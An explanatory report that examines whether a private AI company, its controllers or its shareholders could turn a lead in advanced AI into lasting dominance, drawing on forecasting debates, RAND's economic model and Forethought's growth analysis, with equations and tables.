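# Whether private firms or shareholders could capture a decisive lead from advanced AI

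## What it would mean for a company or its shareholders to capture the lead

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Governments regulate these companies and buy from them, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that no national government was publicly known to run a project at the leading edge of the technology. Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Many writers expect AGI to bring great economic and military power to whoever has it first. Much of the debate assumes that the winner will be a state, usually the United States or China, and treats the companies as that state's contractors or champions.

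A company might instead keep the lead for itself. The question is whether the company, the people who control it or its shareholders could turn a lead in advanced AI into dominance that nobody could reverse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two simultaneous AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Assuming that a state must win means treating the companies' race as only a preliminary to the superpowers' race.

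In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that AI much smarter than people would be a decisive military technology, that no private firm could protect it from Chinese spies, and that no elected government would leave it under the sole command of a chief executive. He had in mind something like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not necessarily outright nationalisation. But he also thought it "quite plausible" that, without state control, the heads of private AI companies could become able to overthrow the US government. His case for state control therefore rests partly on the premise that a private company could capture the lead.

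*An AI Manhattan project is not inevitable* uses history to argue against this kind of forecast. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet, yet governments mostly remain customers for them, because nationalisation is expensive and a state can keep its secrets and its technological edge without it. This argument is reasonable for most technologies but weaker for a single firm with a decisive lead in AI, because many firms came to supply electricity and steel, and none could threaten a government by being far ahead of the others.

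### What makes a lead decisive

The standard term, *decisive strategic advantage*, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with this ability might still be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or might try and fail.

Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive lead also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 but would not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack. For example, a country with nuclear missiles can ruin its enemies without being able to govern them.

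People disagree about how much stronger the holder must be. Mateusz, in an analysis of the US–China race for the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough. The United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq by every measure, yet it failed to impose the governments it wanted. He also cited North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence than the wars because, as he partly concedes, no outside power has much to gain there. In all these cases, the stronger side also accepted some moral limits on what it would do to win, and a company or dictator without those limits would need less of an advantage. Still, the examples are a good reason not to assume that a technological lead would bring world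 domination.

By this standard, most of what people call dominance in business is not decisive. A company with a 90 per cent share of the world market for AI services can still lose its customers, its suppliers can refuse to deliver and a regulator can break it up. A high valuation is weaker still, because it is the price investors put on the company's future profits. A company worth $5 trillion does not have $5 trillion to spend, and its valuation collapses if investors come to believe that a government will take the profits. A temporary lead lasts until rivals have an equally good system. It becomes decisive only if the leader uses that time to gain something that rivals cannot later take away. The result would be *lock-in*, a position that its holder can keep indefinitely and others cannot undo.

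### The company, its controllers and its shareholders

If a company gained a decisive lead, it might not be clear who had won. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, relays his advice to distinguish the people who work on an AI project from those who control it, since very few people can control a large one. A company also has owners, who may not be the people in charge.

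The *controllers* are the founders, executives, directors or trustees who decide what the company does, regardless of how much of it they own. The shareholders have *cash-flow rights*, a claim on the company's profits and value. They may or may not have effective *control rights*, the power to vote on company matters and to appoint or remove directors. The company itself is the organisation, with its staff, money, data centres and models.

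Investors could receive most of the wealth from AGI without controlling it. Suppose a company's founder owns 10 per cent of its shares, with ten votes per share, and outside investors own the other 90 per cent, with one vote per share. For every 100 shares, the founder casts 100 votes and the investors cast 90, so the founder has about 53 per cent of the vote. If the company builds AGI and its value rises from $1 trillion to $20 trillion, the investors' stake grows from $0.9 trillion to $18 trillion. They still cannot remove the founder, who alone decides what the AI does, who may use it and which governments it will serve.

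In a variant of this case, every share has one vote and five investment funds together own 55 per cent. The executives reach every technical milestone in their contracts and collect several billion dollars for doing so. A special tax then takes nearly all the company's profits, and the shares fall back to what the funds paid for them. The funds have earned nothing, but they choose the board and through it control the most powerful technology in the world.

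A company might even capture the lead without its shareholders or its leaders doing so. If its directors pick their own successors and it spends all its revenue on more data centres, it could grow for decades while its shareholders collect no dividend and no individual stays in charge for long.

A share is a claim on a company's profits, usually with a vote attached. The company's data centres and models belong to the company rather than to its shareholders. Shareholders get money when the directors declare a dividend, or when they sell their shares to someone who expects dividends later. A company can also issue several classes of share with different numbers of votes, which, as Bostrom noted, partly separates votes from profits. These are all legal rights, so a shareholder can sue if the directors divert the profits to themselves or ignore a vote, but the judgment helps only if the company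 obeys it or officials can force it to.

A company with a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's full sense could defy any court, including those that protect its own shareholders, so it would no longer have to honour their claims. Shareholders therefore do best if their company beats its rivals but still has to obey the courts. The people who control the company are less exposed to this risk, at least if their power comes from direct command of its staff and AI systems rather than from a legal title.

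### How the question arose

People have doubted a company's chances of capturing the lead since the debate over Bostrom's book began. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend), contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its small size. He added that the group will want to sell the technology, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. In the discussion below the guide, he wrote that even this increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output,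 and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

One reader objected that a company need not outproduce the world if it could control the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate much of a dominant firm's productive property before the firm could start seizing anyone else's. He did allow that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on earth, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent after everyone revised their estimates of what things were worth. He considered this unlikely, and less likely the better people anticipated it.

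Five years later the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that there could be a single winner even in Christiano's picture of the future, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that in the industrial era a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a conqueror needs a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years, which he said is common among technology projects. He added that a project can lengthen its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish, so it never has to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that such a future would include a project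 able to take over the world.

Another commenter noticed that this argument draws a conclusion about companies from evidence about countries. The fair comparison would be a single company sent back 30 years in time, and it is much less obvious that such a company could conquer anything. Christiano's objection also relied on the difference between countries and companies. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease. But a company has to buy its chips, energy and equipment from the rest of the economy. If it refuses to sell what it invents, it earns less than competitors who do sell, and it falls behind in everything money buys. If it had more computing power than all the others together, it would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and Christiano thought it would then make more sense to speak of a coalition of states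 than of a project.

Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could fund a secretive project for several years. The researcher Wei Dai suggested that it would be easier to sell access to an AI system while keeping its workings private, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano thought a company with products that good could take over the world simply by selling them. Kokotajlo doubted this because a company that successful would attract attention, and governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

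Kokotajlo later withdrew part of his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that a company has 100 discoveries that its rivals lack, and that the rivals make 100 discoveries a year. The company is one year ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals make 1,000 discoveries a year and the same 100 secrets give the company a lead of about five weeks. To stay a full year ahead it needs 1,000 secrets, and it will struggle to accumulate them if most of its progress comes from published work that everyone can use. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also said that he had always pictured a company gaining control of the US government, with AI-assisted lobbying, political activism and perhaps some dirty tricks,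 rather than fighting a war against it.

Christiano's numbers are strong evidence against a company capturing the lead by overpowering everyone else. They are much weaker evidence against a company doing so by getting a state to serve its purposes, because it could then use an army and a tax system that it could never have built itself.

Two papers from the summer of 2025 examined the economic and legal sides of this question. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson asked whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In an appendix, he judged it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a company could do the same. Bostrom started from the companies as they now exist and proposed that investors worldwide should be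 able to buy shares in whichever of them builds AGI.

### What a capture would require

For a private capture to succeed, several things have to go right, and they get harder to arrange as the company becomes more conspicuous.

1. The company has to stay ahead. Its rivals will copy its methods, hire its staff, learn from its products and perhaps steal its models, and its lead must outlast all of this for long enough to be of use.

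2. It has to turn better software into wealth and physical capacity: chips, power stations, factories and robots. Other people own nearly all of these today.

3. Someone has to keep control inside the company while its value multiplies, against co-founders, directors, investors and employees who would all have more reason than before to want it.

4. If the shareholders are to be the winners, their claims have to survive too. How much any one of them gains depends on how widely the shares are spread, including the stakes that people hold indirectly through funds, and on whether courts at home and abroad go on enforcing those claims.

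5. The company has to get past antitrust law, which exists to stop private firms from gaining or abusing this sort of market power.

6. It has to deal with the government of the country where it operates. That government can restrict its sales, requisition its products, tax away its profits or take the company over. The company or its leaders would have to persuade the government to hold back, win control of it, or get out of its reach.

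A state with the same lead would face the first two conditions in much the same form, and its own version of the third. The last two would pose little threat to it, because a state makes the law and commands the police and the army.

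## How long one company could stay ahead of its rivals

The longer a company's rivals take to catch up, the more it can do with its lead. A few months might be enough to win customers, but probably not to build power stations and chip factories. Much of the disagreement about private capture is about whether, once AI does most of the research, the forces that make a lead grow by itself will be stronger than those that shrink it.

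### What widens a lead and what closes it

A company would widen its lead fastest by having AI do its AI research. Developers improve their systems partly by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If AI systems found these algorithms, each improvement would help produce the next. Some researchers expect this to cause a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI software that doesn't require new hardware.

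For a single company, such an explosion might increase its lead in software efficiency more than its lead in time. Suppose that better software doubles what a given stock of chips can do every six months, and that company A is six months, or one doubling, ahead of company B. A automates its research and starts to progress four times as fast. Six months later, B reaches the point where A began, but A has made four more doublings, so its software is 16 times as efficient as B's. If B then automates its research, it needs another six months to cover those four doublings. B is six months behind throughout, while the gap in efficiency has grown from 2-fold to 16-fold. If software progress eventually hits a limit, B reaches it six months after A, so A has to use its advantage before then or stop B from automating. Without automation, B would need two years to make up the four doublings.

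A leader can also pull ahead by ordinary commercial means. Compute, the processing power that AI needs, is scarce, and a company with more money can reserve chips, data centres and electricity before its rivals do. The leader's customers show it where the product fails, which helps it improve the next version, and their payments buy more compute. Spending is already very unequal. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI.

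*Technological diffusion*, the spread of a leader's methods to others by copying, hiring, publication, trade or theft, shortens a company's lead. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Rivals learn from a new product that something is possible, which saves them from searching in the wrong places. They can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), so a company that sells access to its best model also supplies its competitors with training material.

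Some developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026 such models, from five Chinese companies, held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributed this to price, since most corporate work does not need the smartest model. Developers who use OpenRouter are probably more willing than most customers to switch models, and the ranking measures text processed rather than money spent, so the leaders may have lost less revenue than it suggests. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion. If customers can get that work done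 cheaply elsewhere, the leader has less money for its next round of chips.

Whether rivals could keep up with a company during an intelligence explosion depends on how good their AI is when the company's research takes off. A rival with only human engineers would fall far behind, because people need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then the product may be obsolete. Ideas might also leak more slowly from a laboratory staffed mainly by software, since AI researchers do not resign and join a competitor, and a spy has fewer people to recruit. But copying something that already works is easier than inventing it, so a rival with slightly older AI researchers might copy almost as fast as the leader invents.

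### When a lead feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026), an economist at the US research organisation RAND, built a mathematical model of these forces. The title refers to a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer contest it. Such a lead does not necessarily let its holder coerce anyone, and Sytsma did not claim that it would be permanent, so it is a weaker condition than decisive strategic advantage or lock-in.

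He modelled two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracked three gaps between them: *x*, the gap in the quality of their technology; *z*, the gap in how widely they use AI; and *h*, the gap in hardware. The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means that the two are level and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The leader begins with a temporary advantage in all three. Once this has faded, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

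$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

$$\dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

$$\dot{h} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

Each $\lambda$ describes how a gap changes on its own. If it is negative, imitation closes the gap; at −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive $\lambda$ means the gap grows faster as it gets larger, and Sytsma used a positive $\lambda_x$ to represent an intelligence explosion. $\beta$ is the strength of learning from use, and $\rho$ is how far better technology leads to wider use. Nobody can run more AI than their hardware allows, so in the first equation the leader learns only from the AI it runs, and in the second $\tau$ pulls its use of AI back towards what its hardware can support. In the third, *y* is the gap in income, which depends on technology, use and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and $\mu$ is how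 strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

When hardware is plentiful, a lead dies away only if

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x \lambda_z > \beta\rho.$$

The first condition fails if an intelligence explosion makes the technology gap compound faster than the gap in use closes. The second fails if better technology and wider use reinforce each other more strongly than imitation erodes a company's lead in them. Sytsma calls this the *development flywheel*, and it can happen without an intelligence explosion, even if $\lambda_x$ is negative.

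When hardware is scarce, and investment responds quickly to productivity, the conditions become

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_h + \mu < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu) > \beta\mu.$$

There is also a condition on $\tau$, which every value in Sytsma's ranges satisfies. The important change is that $\mu$ has replaced $\rho$. Wanting to use more AI no longer helps when chips are scarce, so the outcome depends on how fast the leader turns its income into hardware. Slower investment makes the algebra longer but barely changes the mechanism. When hardware is plentiful, slower investment can delay a divergence but never prevent one.

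Sytsma gave values for several imaginary futures. For the flywheel, he set all three $\lambda$ terms at −0.2, $\beta$ and $\rho$ at 0.9, and $\mu$ at 0.1. The sums in the first conditions are then −0.4 and −0.3, so both conditions are met. The second conditions fail, as shown in the table, which also includes two of his futures with weaker feedback.

| Imaginary future | Hardware plentiful: $\beta\rho$ against $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | Hardware scarce: $\beta\mu$ against $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$ |
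|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, lead grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, lead shrinks slowly |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead shrinks |

With the flywheel values, the gaps eventually double about once a year while hardware is plentiful, but only about every four and a half years once it runs short. Scarcity would stop the gaps from growing if $\mu$ fell below about 0.036, which on Sytsma's scale means investing roughly 3.6 per cent of national output a year in additional AI hardware. In the "stable gap" future, scarcity alone keeps the lead from growing.

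### How much the simulations prove

The most important number in the model is $\lambda_x$, and no historical technology shows how high it could go. Sytsma based his upper limit on work by Tom Davidson and his fellow researcher Daniel Eth. Software progress currently doubles the effective power of a given stock of chips about every six months, a growth rate of $\ln 2 / 0.5 \approx 1.4$ a year. Eth and Davidson thought that automating AI research could plausibly make this three to six times as fast, and Sytsma took four. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation:

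$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53 \text{ a year}$$

He rounded this down to 0.5. The first factor, the quarter that does not leak, matters most for a company, and it is an assumption not based on any measurement. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1.

The calculation also doesn't quite match the model, because it gives the speed at which the gap widens, whereas $\lambda_x$ multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, where *x* equals 1. A leader that improves faster by a fixed 0.53 a year adds the same amount to the gap every year, but with $\lambda_x$ at 0.53 it adds more each year. If a leader starts out 10 per cent better and $\lambda_x$ is 0.5, its technology is about 1.4 million times as good as the follower's after ten years, even if the other terms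 add nothing. The model sets no upper limit on the gap, so its long-run numbers are useful for little except telling convergence from divergence.

Because most of the values are uncertain, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 20-year simulations, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment. He counted how many ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

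| Head start | Runs with a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs with a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead passed the 100-fold threshold in 2,024 of the 4,000 runs. In about 28 per cent of runs the lead was self-widening but had not reached the threshold, and the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after two decades. In the remaining 21 per cent or so the gap was closing. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gap was closing.

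Of the 2,024 runs, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel alone drove 2, because a shortage of hardware soon limits growth in the use of AI. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma put the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The quickest run took about three years.

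The overall share of runs that reached the 100-fold gap, about 50 per cent, mostly reflects how much of Sytsma's range for $\lambda_x$ lies above zero, so it should not be read as the probability of dominance. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and values above zero build in an intelligence explosion. That applied to five-eighths of the draws, or about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached the gap, against only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely could accept every equation and still conclude that extreme dominance was rare.

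Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy he tried combined tight limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its research and its hardware investment. This policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of runs with one. A government could impose such limits, but a rival company could not.

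### From two economies to two companies

Sytsma did not apply his model to companies, and only some of it applies well to them. Learning from use fits a company better than a country, because a company can see how customers use its own products, while competing firms in the same country do not share what they learn.

A company's spending on hardware depends less on its income than a country's investment does. A poor country has to invest mostly out of its own output, but a company with little revenue can buy as many chips as its investors will pay for. This helps companies that are behind for as long as investors think they can catch up. If investors stop believing that, funding can stop within months, which might make the leader's advantage decisive even if it wasn't before.

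Competition for hardware could also be harsher than in the model, where each economy builds its own. AI companies bid for many of the same chips, so the leader's purchases leave fewer for everyone else. The leader might also buy a struggling rival, including its data centres, if antitrust law allowed it.

The biggest difference between companies and countries is probably the speed of diffusion. Even at the fastest imitation Sytsma allowed, a technology gap takes about 2.3 years to halve. AI companies can hire each other's staff, buy from the same suppliers and study each other's products as soon as they appear. The gaps in technology and use would each have to halve by themselves in about nine months to cancel the flywheel values while hardware is plentiful. That seems quite plausible between two companies in the same city, though it would be extraordinary between two countries. A leading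 company also has to stay ahead of the best of several followers.

Sytsma assumed that AGI can replace human workers in every task and that it reliably does what its operators want. A company could not take either assumption for granted. If it automated its research with AI it could not control, it would not capture any resulting lead.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has tracked which model ranks first since March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days, until February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

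These figures understate how long companies led, because a new top model often replaces one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini was first for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Based on the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI also seems to have held first place from December 2025 until at least June 2026, with four models from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. A six-month lead is therefore not unusual for a company, even at the recent pace of releases.

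But OpenAI was barely ahead in June. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the margin of error around each score spanned about 11 points. Epoch counts a change of leader however small the difference, and notes that several leads would have lasted somewhat longer if it ignored insignificant differences. A company whose lead helps it get further ahead should be first by a growing margin, and these scores show no sign of that.

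Chinese developers are further behind, but they too have stayed within reach. Every model that led the index from 2023 onwards came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. So the United States has kept its lead even as the leading company has changed. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was one of the two developers whose combined spending was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. Its GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. Even a very large advantage in compute seems to have given a lead of months rather than years, perhaps because Zhipu could learn from what others had already done.

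The lag of the best open-weight models is a useful check, because everyone can use them, including rivals that have fallen behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months on average, or around 7 points on the index. By May 2026, its estimate for the period since January was four months and 8 points. On these figures, the gap in points grew by about a seventh in seven months. The lead may be slowly widening, but rounding could account for much of the change, and one unusually good or bad release can move such an average.

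The newest estimates show a longer lag but cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Because the tests differ, these figures do not show that the lag has grown from the four months reported in May. They do suggest that open models are further behind in some demanding fields than their overall scores imply, which could matter a great deal if one of those fields were AI research.

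A lag in months can also be measured in two ways, as scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward measure is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, and the forward measure is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. The two are equal if the leader and follower keep the same pace. But in the example of companies A and B, B is six months behind by the backward measure and two years behind by the forward one if it cannot automate its research. Epoch uses the backward measure, so an intelligence explosion at one company could begin without lengthening Epoch's lags at first.

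Fast progress across the industry also doesn't show that the leader is pulling further ahead. If every company's systems could handle tasks twice as long every few months, a rival three months behind would still be three months behind. Even if AI did half of the leading company's research, that would not by itself make $\lambda_x$ positive, because the next company's AI might be doing nearly as much. Evidence of a growing lead would be a leader whose AI makes it faster than its rivals by a growing amount. Up to mid-2026, neither the turnover at the top of the index nor the small margins there show this. On balance, the public record suggests that leads last weeks or months and have not clearly lengthened since GPT-4.

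Epoch dates a model's lead from its release, so that record cannot show a lead held by a system that a company uses only internally, which is the case that matters most. Epoch's table includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but gives it no score. If one company finished a model in January and released it in June, while another finished an equally good one in April and released it in May, the second company would appear to be a month ahead when it was really three months behind. A company that appears to be behind may also have a better model that it hasn't released.

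A company that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to keep its best model to itself. Selling access brings in revenue, but it gives rivals answers to train on and takes up chips the company could use for research. If research became the more valuable use, the company might sell an older model and keep the new one for its own work. Its lead could then grow even if the gap between its public models and those of its rivals stayed small.

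## Whether one company could outgrow the world economy

A company would have to grow extremely fast to turn a lead in software into physical capacity. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that a company could grow that fast. He builds on an argument about countries, in which the leader grows faster than everyone else until it produces most of the world's output.

### Growth that speeds up with size

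Countries have recently grown at roughly constant rates, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent a year and one is eight times as large, it stays eight times as large. AGI could end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, which would raise its output and pay for more chips and robots. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrated this with the formula

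$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The formula can't hold for ever, since it makes output infinite at time $1/(kY_0)$, but the gap between two countries could become enormous long before then. Take a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than a follower's. At 3 per cent growth, the follower is about 14 years behind. If both countries move along the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower. Davidson acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

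Trade makes this harder for a single country. If the others trade with one another, they grow like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent, and Davidson calculated that if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would be about 72 per cent. In his scenario where the leader stops trading, output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, because no country can make advanced chips by itself, but the leader would still produce more than half of the world total.

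The objection that worried Davidson most was technological diffusion. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling to them. Their AI would show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and Germany could then use those robots to build more. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Davidson tentatively concluded that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Even then, the others might catch up once technology reached its limits, unless the leader had used its advantage to seize unclaimed resources, particularly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

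A company would find some of this easier than a government would, because it can refuse sales that would help its rivals, while a government has to restrain many competing firms. But a company starts with far less than a quarter of world output.

### The race for physical capital

In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable systems. It automates its research before anyone else, makes rapid progress, and uses the investment this attracts to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. If AI comes to do far more thinking than people can, the company then controls nearly all of the world's intellectual labour. It must still come to own more physical capital, such as machines, factories and power stations, than everyone else combined before a second company automates research and ends the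 monopoly.

Davidson put the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output of roughly $100 trillion. He generously assumed that the company could acquire $1 trillion of capital and still have nine months of monopoly left. If its machines could build a complete copy of themselves every month, its capital would double nine times, to $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

The same calculation works for other assumptions. A company with capital $K$ needs $\log_2(R/K)$ doublings to match the rest of the world's capital $R$. With $1 trillion against $400 trillion, that is $\log_2(400) \approx 8.6$. If the rest of the world's capital is growing as well, the time needed is

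$$t = \frac{\log_2(R/K)}{1/d_c - 1/d_r}$$

where $d_c$ is how long the company's capital takes to double and $d_r$ is how long everyone else's takes. If $d_r$ is no longer than $d_c$, the company never catches up.

| Company's starting capital and doubling time | Rest of world stays at $400 trillion | Rest of world grows 3% a year | Rest of world doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, one month | 8.6 months | 8.7 months | 9.0 months |
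| $10 trillion, one month | 5.3 months | 5.3 months | 5.6 months |
| $1 trillion, one year | 8.6 years | 9.0 years | 17.3 years |
| $10 trillion, one year | 5.3 years | 5.6 years | 10.6 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the company's starting capital. Starting with ten times as much capital saves only 3.3 doublings. With $10 trillion, the company could overtake the rest of the world within nine months if its machines copied themselves every 1.7 months instead of every month. Davidson estimated that the doubling time immediately after AGI would be about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, less than half a per cent of what everyone else had.

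Growth elsewhere could also decide a close race. If the rest of the world doubled its capital every two years, it would have about $519 trillion after nine months, slightly more than the company's $512 trillion. But the company might grow faster as it learned from building its machines. If its doubling time halved with every three doublings, it could start at about 2.4 months and still reach $400 trillion within the nine months.

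Davidson later added a note to the essay saying that he should have started from the machines a company could design just after a software intelligence explosion, when its AI would be much better than the first AGI. He therefore thought the company's chances were better than he had first believed.

He explained the change in the discussion that followed. He had originally worried that once the rest of the world also had AGI, its larger stock of capital would let it build more, learn more from building, and improve its machines faster than the company could. But if the company's AI was still much smarter, the company could learn more from each machine it built. Its advantage in thinking would end only when software progress ran out and the others caught up. The company would therefore have to overtake them by then, but it would have longer to prepare and better AI to help.

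In the version Davidson thought most plausible, a company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that can double in number every month at first and then faster. Its capital would need to double 10.6 times to reach $400 trillion. To fit those doublings into six months, each would have to take about 13 per cent less time than the one before. Davidson still expected such a company to fail, even without government intervention.

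The company may not need half of the world's capital, though, because output also depends on labour. In a standard economic formula that gives capital a weight of one-third and labour two-thirds, a company with ten times as much effective labour as everyone else could match their output with only 1 per cent of their capital, or $4 trillion. But this assumes that labour can readily replace machines. If each machine needs a fixed amount of labour to run it, extra AI labour adds nothing and the company needs about half of the capital. Davidson expected AI to depend heavily on physical inputs, which puts the company in his scenario closer to the second case.

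### Bottlenecks and suppliers

To double every month, Davidson's company would have to add $256 trillion of capital in the ninth month alone, more than two and a half times what the whole world now produces in a year. It would also need the land, metals and energy to do so. Rapid self-replication is physically possible, since bacteria copy themselves in less than an hour under good conditions, but no industry has come close to it.

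An average doubling time also doesn't show the slowest part of the process. If robots can assemble a factory in a week but its transformers take a year to arrive, the factory takes a year. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, describes data-centre builders already waiting for permits, chips and electricity from overloaded grids. Better AI might find ways to use less of whatever is scarce, but it would still have to test its designs on real equipment, which somebody would have to build first.

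The company would also depend on suppliers that have monopolies of their own. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips themselves. Suppose the leading AI company is six months ahead and asks ASML to help it design a better machine. ASML can demand a large share of the profits and, if the AI company refuses, wait six months and make a deal with its rival. The leader could offer to buy ASML, hire away its engineers or go directly to the firms that supply its parts. But ASML took years to build up its equipment and knowledge, and even a much more efficient newcomer would probably need months to reproduce them. Suppliers have less bargaining power if the lead is longer, or if the leader can stop its rivals from ever catching up.

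Today's AI companies are in a much weaker position than this hypothetical leader. Anthropic, for example, rents some of its computing power from xAI, a direct competitor owned by SpaceX, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The investment-research company PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

### How much of the gains an innovator keeps

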